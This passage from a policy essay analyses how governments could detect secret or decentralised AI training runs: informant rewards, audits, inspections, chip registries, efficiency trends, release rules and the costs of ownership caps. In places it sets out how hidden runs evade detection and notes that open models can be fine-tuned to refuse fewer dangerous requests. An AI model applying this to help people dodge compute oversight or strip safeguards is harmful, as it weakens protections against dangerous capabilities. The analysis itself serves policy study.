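Anyone who works on a secret training run might report it. Rahman considers this a particular weakness of spreading a run over many sites, because a small team could operate a single secure data centre.

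Rahman recommends the model used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports and protects them from employer retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar scheme at BIS for violations of chip export rules, with anonymous reporting. It passed the Senate in 2026, but Shepardson and Freifeld do not mention rewards among the chip measures in the defence bill. Rahman also wants a parallel scheme for unauthorised training runs, which the act would not cover.

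The earlier formula for leaks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance of at least one report if everyone decides independently. Suppose each site has one worker, whose chance of reporting the run, p, is 0.5%. The chance of a report is then about 16% with the 34 sites in Rahman's scenario for 10^25 FLOP, and about 96% with the 625 sites in the scenario that matches Llama 3.1-405B. A reward that raised p to 2% would increase the chance with 34 sites to about 50%.

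Nobody knows the true value of p, and the assumption that members decide independently whether to talk matters just as much. People in a conspiracy often know each other, share beliefs and fear the same punishment. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the organiser has recruited a group so loyal that nobody will ever talk, and a 10% chance that each member has a 5% probability of talking. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance of a report is 8% for 34 people and only 10% for 625, and it cannot exceed 10% for a group of any size.

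Rewards also work better in some cases than in others. A company's server technician may gladly give up the job for a share of a large fine. Volunteers who joined a project because they believe in open AI have less reason to betray it, and if the members have little money, a percentage of their fines may not be worth much. But a project that recruits thousands of strangers cannot ensure that all of them are loyal.

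Unlike registries and licences, informants can report old chips as easily as new ones, so a government could start paying for reports without waiting for new hardware.

### Purchase audits and short-notice inspections

Rahman estimates that the hardware for the 625-site run would cost $441 million, and expects officials in a market economy to notice a private organisation spending that much. They could audit its accounts for undeclared chips, much as banks look for customers who split cash deposits. The auditors would also find chips bought years earlier, if the records still existed.

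The same method is much weaker against separate owners. One person's accounts would show a single legal purchase of about $25,000. An auditor would have to compare many buyers and look for signs of a common organiser, such as payments from the same source or deliveries to the same address. Volunteers who paid for their own chips and received them at home would leave no such signs.

Once officials suspect a site, they can inspect it. Rahman cites as a precedent New START, the nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Those inspectors went to declared military bases, however, so they already knew where to look. At the same rate, inspectors could visit 36 sites during a two-year training run. If they chose at random from 100,000 buildings, 34 of which contained hidden chips, they would have about a 1% chance of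 finding any. If they followed leads, and one lead in ten was correct, the chance would be 98%.

Inspections are therefore most useful after a registry, a location check or an informant has narrowed the search. BIS currently has little capacity to follow leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

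Finding one site may not stop the run, because newer training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let a run continue after it loses some of its computers. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. The first site might contain evidence that leads to the others, such as the addresses of machines it communicated with. In a well-hidden network, that evidence might lead only to a relay server in another country.

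### Which measures work against whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, on chips, outside them and among staff, so that someone who evades one may still be caught by another. Rahman also takes a layered approach and rates six measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
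|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

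The ratings are Rahman's judgements rather than results from his simulations, and they are not entirely consistent. He rates caps on internet speed as highly effective against private groups, but elsewhere calls them probably ineffective because a determined developer could evade them. He more consistently doubts that monitoring traffic would work, because encryption hides the content and a developer can add pauses and irregular bursts without slowing the chips.

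Rahman had in mind a wealthy developer with up to 16 H100-equivalents at each site. The registry probably deserves a lower rating against people with one GPU each, because every entry would be lawful. The memory limit would do nothing against them. Rewards for informants might work better, since such a group would need far more members, but only if some of them were not devoted to the cause.

Half of the measures are weaker against states than against private groups, and none is stronger. An American reward scheme can hardly protect an engineer at a secret site run by a foreign government. A state can also order its own companies to keep quiet, and if it has chip factories, it can leave some of their output off the register. Plan A would therefore put the other country's auditors inside the factories.

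## When a capable model needs less hardware

Registries, informants and inspections can expose people who work together, but someone who can do harm with a single machine needs no partners who might inform on them and creates no traffic between sites that could be detected. How soon one machine will be enough depends on whether the person wants to run a finished model, adapt it or train a new one.

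### What one machine can do

Very large models now run on home computers. According to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on one RTX 4090 gaming card. The model has open weights, so anyone can download its parameters. At four to eight bits each, the parameters take up roughly 370 to 750 GB, but the card holds only 24 GB, so most of them stayed in the computer's ordinary memory. This is practical because the model is a mixture of experts and uses only some of its parameters for each token. The memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty would not prevent this, because it counts only memory attached to AI accelerators.

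A home computer runs such a model slowly and cannot run thousands of copies at once. These limits matter to someone planning mass fraud, but much less to someone who needs one good set of instructions.

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Models small enough to run on one gaming card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to 12 months for models that run on a card costing under $2,500. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

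An owner can also fine-tune an open model, for example to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Retraining all of a model with 32 billion parameters takes seven H100s, at 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Training only a small set of added parameters leaves the original 64 GB of weights unchanged, so one H100 is enough.

Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about seven months with 8-bit arithmetic. But DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and the ratio could be very different for a model that solves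 long problems. The owner of the chips also needs access to a teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, the company running it can look for customers who request suspicious amounts of text.

The table gives rough examples for one H100 at half its 16-bit peak speed.

| Task | Example | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | A 1,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^13 | Seconds |
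| Adapt | The same model, further trained on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| Distil | A 5-billion-parameter student, trained on 100 billion tokens from that model | 9 × 10^21 | 7 months |
| Train from scratch | A 5-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^23 | 29 years |

In the distillation example, generating the text takes about twice as much computing as training the student on it. An owner could save most of that by downloading text that someone else has already generated.

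A limit on chips would do almost nothing to stop people from running or lightly adapting a model that is already public. It would still make training from scratch very slow, though the delay would shrink each year as training methods improve.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. If the yearly gain is g, a model that takes C operations today will take

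C / g^t

after t years. With a threefold gain, a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22, after five years. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, could perform that many operations in about a month with 8-bit arithmetic. The EU's threshold would still be 10^25, and the new model would be 240 times below it.

The answer depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about g. The table applies several estimates to the same five years.

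| Basis for the estimate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | under 1.5 | over 10^24 | over 2 years |
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.9 | 4 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 1 month |
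| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^20 | 2 hours |

The last row is hard to believe, and Epoch AI's guess ranges from twofold to 50-fold a year. Good data is scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date. The guess also includes gains from better training data and from refinement after the main training run, and such a rate may not last five years.

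The lower estimates come from experiments that bear more directly on small actors. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from small language models and measured how much extra compute they then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. After adding estimates from other research, they could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period.

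Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to innovations that help more as training runs grow. The biggest was the move from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, the Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small budgets. However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the calculation extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude.

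Better data may favour small actors, partly because anyone can download the improved public datasets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have less room for useless text.

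A gain of about twofold to threefold a year therefore seems a reasonable assumption for someone training on a few chips. Assuming twofold instead of threefold adds only three years to the time before 16 H100s can train a 10^25 FLOP model in a month, making it eight years instead of five.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, a cluster worth $500,000 in 2025 would cost less than $90,000 in 2030. A limit in H100-equivalents would still allow the same amount of computing, but many more people could afford to buy that much.

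### What the 2026 jump in pretraining means for small actors

Pretraining is the main training run, before any reinforcement learning. Its results show up in the model's loss, or prediction error, which researchers also express as "perplexity". In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models on code they had not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

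METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the figures. Its paper *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster.

Multiplying the threefold yearly gain by seven would be a mistake, because Ho and colleagues asked how much compute a fixed level of performance requires, while METR's graph shows performance by release date. The graph doesn't distinguish between a bigger training run and a more efficient one. In a reply on an online forum, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the delayed research and extra compute then took effect together.

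Other measures do not show the same jump. METR researchers have suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the sample of unseen data was small but doubts that this produced the pattern.

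The analysis shows that the models of one very large developer, OpenAI, began improving much faster, but not that a person with 16 H100s can now train a better model than before, because OpenAI's methods may be secret and may not work at that scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations bring little benefit in small training runs or even make them worse.

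Small actors could still benefit indirectly. If open models stay about three months behind closed ones, users of open models will be able to download most of the improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly because of work done by AI. If some of those algorithms suit small computers, the estimates in the table above would be too low.

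### Who gets a new capability first

Pilz and colleagues argue that efficiency gains spread capabilities without removing the largest developers' lead. They describe a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent, f_h converts money into computing, and f_a converts computing into performance. Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that reaching a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model.

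Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain performance. The largest developer reaches that performance first. After more efficiency gains, a medium-sized company can train a model with the same ability, and eventually an individual can. By then, the largest developer has a stronger model. Its lead may be even greater in practice, because the biggest companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret.

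Pilz and colleagues therefore see the time between the first developer and the last as a chance to prepare. A rough formula for its length, if each actor has to train its own model, is

years = ln(C_large / C_small) / ln(g)

Sixteen H100s running for a year with 8-bit arithmetic perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Their owner would match those runs in ten years if training methods became twice as efficient each year, in six years if they became three times as efficient each year, and in three years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

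Small actors don't have to wait those years if somebody publishes the weights. The best open model is only 93 days behind, so there have recently been closer to three months to prepare before anyone with the hardware to run it has the capability. Theft of the weights could shorten that time further. Chip limits can delay independent training by years, but when small actors get a capability now depends mostly on what a few large developers release.

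The argument is also weaker for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. One H100 could do that much computation in little more than two days. A small laboratory might develop a dangerous biological tool before any large company does, in which case nobody would get an early warning from frontier models.

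Even a general model may have dangerous abilities that its developer fails to notice before release. Governments can use the delay only if developers test their models properly and share what they find, so Pilz and colleagues want the largest developers to do both.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest response to erosion is to lower the limit as fast as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, which is within MIRI's range for consumer PC hardware. Gaming PCs would then need registration, and officials would have to find millions of them, although they already doubt they could find clusters of 16 chips.

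A schedule also has to assume a rate of improvement in advance. If methods actually improve twofold a year, the limit after four years should be one H100, and the schedule's limit of a fifth of an H100 would be five times too strict. If they improve tenfold a year, a fifth of an H100 would be far too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a mechanism for updating a threshold, which would let regulators respond to evidence instead of committing to a rate, though they would still be reacting to methods that developers had already used.

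Whether a threshold should fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to stop anyone from building a model with a known dangerous ability has to fall as building such a model takes less hardware. But a threshold meant to select the most advanced models for testing, because nobody knows yet what they can do, may have to rise as more companies pass it. The argument from Pilz and colleagues supports the second purpose, but it is no reason to think that older models that need less hardware have become safe.

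### Triggers based on capability

A rule could instead apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, however little computing it took. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan as a promise by each company not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A company that used a more efficient training method would reach the limit sooner but would still be bound by it.

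Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over exactly, particularly if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

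Regulators would also need a common test. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity scores depend on the data and on how each company divides text into tokens, so the same score can mean different things for two families of models. Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but they can miss an ability, and some only work once the model exists, whereas a regulator can estimate training compute before the run begins.

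A capability trigger works only if the developer measures the model and reports the result, and someone training alone at home who hides the run will do neither. The trigger is more useful for deciding which models a large company may release.

### Controlling the release of weights

Pilz and colleagues call publishing a model's weights irreversible, because the developer gives up all control over later use. A company that offers the model only through an online service can block dangerous requests, close accounts, correct mistakes and give outside researchers supervised access. A rule might require a developer to show that a model lacks certain abilities before publishing it, or to wait until others have prepared defences. Officials would then oversee perhaps a few dozen developers instead of everyone with a gaming PC.

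The main difficulty is that the rule has to cover nearly every country with a capable developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, so an American law alone would not have kept it off home computers. If China alone had stopped such releases, people could still have downloaded Ergo, an Amazon model that Raschka found was 177 days behind the frontier. Losing the Chinese model would have added at most 84 days to the delay.

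A government also can't recall models that people have already copied, and better fine-tuning could make those models more dangerous without any new release. Open weights support independent research and reduce dependence on a few companies. A release rule based on vague fears could sacrifice these benefits for very little safety. The case for such a rule is strongest when tests have found a specific, serious ability that older open models lack.

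### Restricting research into efficient training

The draft treaty would restrict research that could weaken the chip limits. *Article VIII*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, covers research into decentralised training and "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". It also covers research into better methods of creating frontier models, more efficient AI chips and approaches to AI other than machine learning.

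A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each line of restricted research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The body could change the categories as the field developed.

A single published method can help everyone who owns a GPU, so stopping its development early could do more than any number of inspections. But researchers can test many such ideas with little compute. The first DiLoCo experiments, for example, used a model with 150 million parameters. A ban on this research would therefore need to cover small laboratories and individuals, whose work is much harder to monitor than a data centre. It also could not withdraw methods that are already public, including DiLoCo.

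In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. The article's notes cite the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mathematics that also helps a hospital train a model on its own computers would probably be harder to keep secret than a bomb design.

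The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a research ban may be less necessary under a strict limit on training. If much of the measured progress came from using a few innovations in ever larger runs, stopping the larger runs would slow progress too. But the limit would do less to slow improvements in data, which Patel and Han found to matter more than new methods in small runs. The article does not mention data, but its wording on methods of creating frontier models might be broad enough to include it.

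### Building defences before capabilities spread

If some diffusion is unavoidable, society can try to make it less harmful. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers use their lead for defence. A company with a stronger model could find and fix software weaknesses before people with weaker models exploited them. Even if small actors eventually had equally good models, a large company could run far more copies and search more code.

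This approach doesn't require locating any GPUs, and it protects against foreign governments and stolen models as well as hobbyists. But a lead of 93 days would be short, because after a weakness is found, someone has to write a fix, and the owners of hospitals, power stations and old home routers have to install it.

In some fields, attackers may keep the advantage however good the defenders' models are. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model, for which even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure. Testing and manufacturing a treatment would also take time, even with a better model. They advise governments to watch for early signs of abilities that favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict their spread, since a defence may not be ready when the model weights become available.

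## What limits on small owners cost

A limit on chip ownership applies to everyone, including the great majority who would never join a secret training run. Lowering the limit forces evaders to recruit more people, but it also restricts more harmless owners. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest eight H100s per person, and MIRI's draft treaty allows sixteen per unregistered cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, lists two with looser limits. Licensing or monitoring would start at about 100 H100s in one and about 1,000 in the other.

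### Who is over each limit

The table uses a price of $30,000 per H100 and counts three top gaming cards as one H100. The fourth column shows how many owners, each exactly at the limit, could together perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two months if pooling their chips lost no computing power.

| Limit (H100-equivalents) | Cost of reaching it | Same speed in gaming cards | Owners needed for the pooled run | Who would be over it |
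|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 3 | 100,000 | A researcher with four H100s, or anyone with one B200 |
| 8 | $240,000 | 24 | 12,500 | A laboratory with two eight-chip H100 servers |
| 16 | $480,000 | 48 | 6,250 | A start-up with one server of eight B200s |
| 100 | $3 million | 300 | 1,000 | A large university supercomputer |

A gamer with one card is far below every limit, but a university may not be. A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), but those GPUs often belong to the university, and a cap per owner would count them all together. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. At that rate, a university with 300 active users would have about 107. Even if they were all A100s, which are about a third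 as fast as H100s, they would equal about 36 H100s, more than twice the limit of 16.

A cap per owner therefore penalises sharing chips. If a hundred of those researchers each bought an A100 and kept it at home, they would all comply, but the chips would be much harder for officials to find.

Some owners who would exceed the limits are clearly harmless. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system with 12 H200 chips at its main site in Graz, which run AI models for many users at once. The chips have 1,692 GB of total memory, so the cluster would exceed the 1,280 GB limit in MIRI's treaty. Delta, a research computer described in *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), has 320 H100-generation chips and would exceed every limit in the table.

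Registration would burden these owners less than a ban. Under MIRI's treaty, they could keep their chips in a supervised building and use them remotely. People under a strict ownership cap could rent chips instead, but renting is expensive for continuous use. In September 2026, Amazon charged $55.04 an hour for eight H100s, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). At that price, renting nonstop for six months costs as much as buying the chips. Few academics could pay that, since 85% of those in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing.

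A fixed limit also affects more people as hardware gets cheaper, as Ball warned in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. If the price of computing power keeps falling by 30% a year, the rate Alexander gives, reaching the 16-chip limit will cost about $14,000 by 2035, which some enthusiasts would pay. A regulator could raise the limit to spare them, but that would give pooled projects more computing power while better training methods reduce the amount they need.

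### How an H100 compares with a gaming card

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book claimed that AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. Critics in an online discussion objected that this compared AI chips with ordinary processors (CPUs), when a limit would affect owners of gaming cards first. Someone who had helped write the passage agreed that an H100 AI chip is probably less than ten times better than a top gaming card. He still thought the comparison with ordinary computers helped show how burdensome a treaty would be, because banning the best gaming cards would be "not so bad" but banning laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible.

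The best available estimates suggest that a data-centre GPU is about three times as powerful as a high-end gaming GPU. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s in computing power. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times faster than gaming GPUs at training large models in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. But gaming GPUs cost less than a tenth as much, so in theory they provide three to six times more computing power per dollar. A hundred of them would cost under $300,000, compared with about $1 million for 33 H100s.

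Gaming cards compare less well on memory, since they usually have 16 to 32 GB and an H100 has 80 GB. Pluralis argues that consumer hardware is closer to AI chips than people expect, citing Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip that can have 128 GB. But by Pluralis's own figures, the H100 can move data to and from its memory eight times faster. The H100's advantage in arithmetic is even larger, so the M3 Max is a poor substitute for it in training, even though a large model fits in the M3 Max's memory.

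If a top gaming card has a third of an H100's speed, a legal definition of "AI chip" could easily include it. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the team behind Plan A, defines an AI chip as one with at least 4,000 units of total processing performance, roughly a quarter of an H100's, and enough performance relative to its area. The gaming card would have about 5,300 units. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips, so their treaty measures the total capacity of a cluster.

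American export rules instead depend on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres. IAPS recommends keeping this test for now because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. Alexander suggests that ordinary owners can use an easier test and check the price, because a device that costs less than $40,000 does not contain an H100. This works for someone worried about a laptop, but not for the owner of 50 gaming cards, who would exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents if gaming cards counted.

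### Why some people accept the loss

Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that something would be lost under their limit of eight, but they accept the loss because they think a limit that is too high could kill everyone. In simple terms, a stricter limit is worth its cost if

Δp × L > c

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of extinction, L the loss if extinction happens, and c the total cost of the stricter limit. Suppose the limit costs owners $5 billion, and L counts only the 8 billion people now alive, at $1 million each. Then L is $8 × 10^15, and the limit is worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 in a million.

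The figures are invented, but they illustrate why complaints from hobbyists do not move people who share this view. An opponent has to argue that the stricter limit would not reduce the risk even that much, or that it would do much greater harm, such as making tyranny more likely. The same calculation could also justify reducing the limit from eight chips to one, and then to none.

Scher and colleagues would not extend monitoring to consumer computers. They doubt that governments could do it and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. But they also expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually if training methods keep improving, which is one reason they want to restrict research. Their plan therefore protects the privacy of people with home computers partly by limiting what researchers may study and publish.

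They accept that governments could abuse some of the treaty's powers, including monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They propose safeguards such as shared international control and narrowly defined powers. But they consider the current race more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unprecedented power. That argument will persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a risk of government abuse now to prevent a much more distant danger.

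### Whether chip rules create a surveillance state

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. In his reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander distinguishes the direct harm of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. The ban on cocaine, for example, directly deprives people who enjoy the drug, but enforcing it also led to unannounced police raids and helped create drug cartels. He expects the chip rules to raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few per cent and sees little reason why inspecting chip factories and large data centres would do harm comparable to that of drug enforcement.

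His model is the American system for controlling medicines such as Xanax. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are.

Ball also compared AI regulation to drug policy, but he had the War on Drugs in mind. Chip production is closer to Alexander's example of medicines, because nobody can make an advanced AI chip in a hidden workshop, but the large smuggling trade in finished chips is closer to the War on Drugs. Plan A mostly regulates factories and large buyers, where the comparison with medicines works well. A cap on what individuals may own would require enforcement against people who already have chips, so Ball's warning applies to it more strongly.

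Alexander adds that Americans already live with extensive surveillance. Banks monitor payments, and OpenAI staff have debated whether to report a user's alarming conversations to the police. This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts those practices but calls a chip registry dystopian. Some of his readers replied that they also oppose bank monitoring and drug controls, and his argument gives them no reason to accept another such system.

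*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, raises the more serious objection that devices attached to data-centre cables would give governments physical access to nearly all AI activity in readable form. Plan A would protect some consumer conversations by forbidding companies to store them. But the critique says that this guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, that another 100 million would have a weaker one, and that up to 100 billion would have none. The plan also bans new open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running the latest models at home.

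One of Plan A's authors replied that three of the four alternatives he discussed would allow worse surveillance, and that only the fourth, Plan S, could seriously be called less worrying. He also said that Plan A would still work without the ban on open models and with much more private computing. If so, there is a strong case for making those changes. Even then, a government could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. Alexander concedes a similar danger, that a less idealistic government might ban open models but drop Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research, which is meant to spread power.

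His comparison with medicines is therefore a good defence of a chip registry, which records who owns hardware, but a much weaker defence of a system that could let officials read what people ask an AI.

### Quotas and redesigned chips

Plan A does not restrict today's phones and computers. If consumer hardware were on track to reach about twice its present level, governments might introduce tradable quotas, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. If they did both, the quotas would cover only ordinary chips, and manufacturers could sell unlimited redesigned ones.

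Under a tradable quota, governments would cap the total computing power of the chips that manufacturers could sell and issue permits for that amount. A manufacturer that wanted to sell more than its permits allowed would have to buy permits from another. Customers would not need a licence, but they would pay a higher price. Suppose a gaming card costs $2,000 and doubling the price halves demand. If the quota allowed only half as many cards as people would otherwise buy, the price would rise to $4,000.

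Permits could become very expensive in an economic boom. In the Plan A scenario, robots have a separate cap, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. A quota also limits how many chips exist without controlling who buys them, so a well-funded secret project could outbid gamers.

Redesigning chips is difficult because graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large tables of numbers. A manufacturer cannot remove that ability from a graphics card, but it can make training slow, for example by reducing the card's memory. If training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter and running a model takes two, a card with 16 GB can run a model with up to 8 billion parameters but train one with at most 1 billion. Limiting memory would therefore still let owners use AI privately to some extent. A group could also split a larger model among more cards, with the losses that splitting involves.

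IAPS reports that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to do this, because it encourages businesses to buy more expensive products. Some owners object to any hardware that deliberately limits what they can do with it. Their objection is stronger if the limit relies on software that detects training and shuts it down, because that would put a monitor inside every computer, whereas a card with less memory would not need one.

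Neither measure would affect cards that people already own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a recall as impractical and suggests that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. Officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a state or large company using gaming cards at scale. Small groups could still use them to run or fine-tune models, so police would have to deal with any misuse. As long as pooled gaming cards remain so far behind data centres, exempting consumer GPUs seems better than restricting millions of gamers.

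### What small actors could do if left free

Training across many owners' chips could use data that people will not hand over to an AI company. Kryś and colleagues suggest that models trained this way might be more personal and better suited to local needs. For example, ten hospitals with eight H100s each could train a shared model on their patients' records. Each hospital would keep its records and share only its changes to the model. This reduces the risk to privacy but does not remove it, because the hospitals calculate those changes from the records.

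Every hospital in this example complies with a cap of eight chips, but MIRI's draft treaty would count their 80 chips as one cluster because they work together. The treaty lets its technical body make exceptions for medical technology, so the hospitals could ask for one. Volunteers who wanted to train a general model for a neglected language would have a harder time getting an exception, since none of those listed obviously covers them.

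Supporters of decentralised training also hope it will reduce dependence on a few large companies. Pluralis, which would profit from such training, wants a publicly owned competitor to those companies and guaranteed access to general models that people can adapt. Academic researchers could benefit too. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites an Epoch AI count that includes none from academia.

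Pooled training is unlikely to challenge the largest companies directly, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead. A pooled model that is a year or two behind could still help people whom a company refuses to serve or overcharges. Open-weight models already give those people an alternative at much lower cost, so pooled training would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights.

Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish their research. Alexander reports its forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power, though he is less optimistic about this than Plan A. That outcome would make it harder for one company to dominate, but individuals would still depend on companies for the best models.

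Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall.

### Which disagreements are about values

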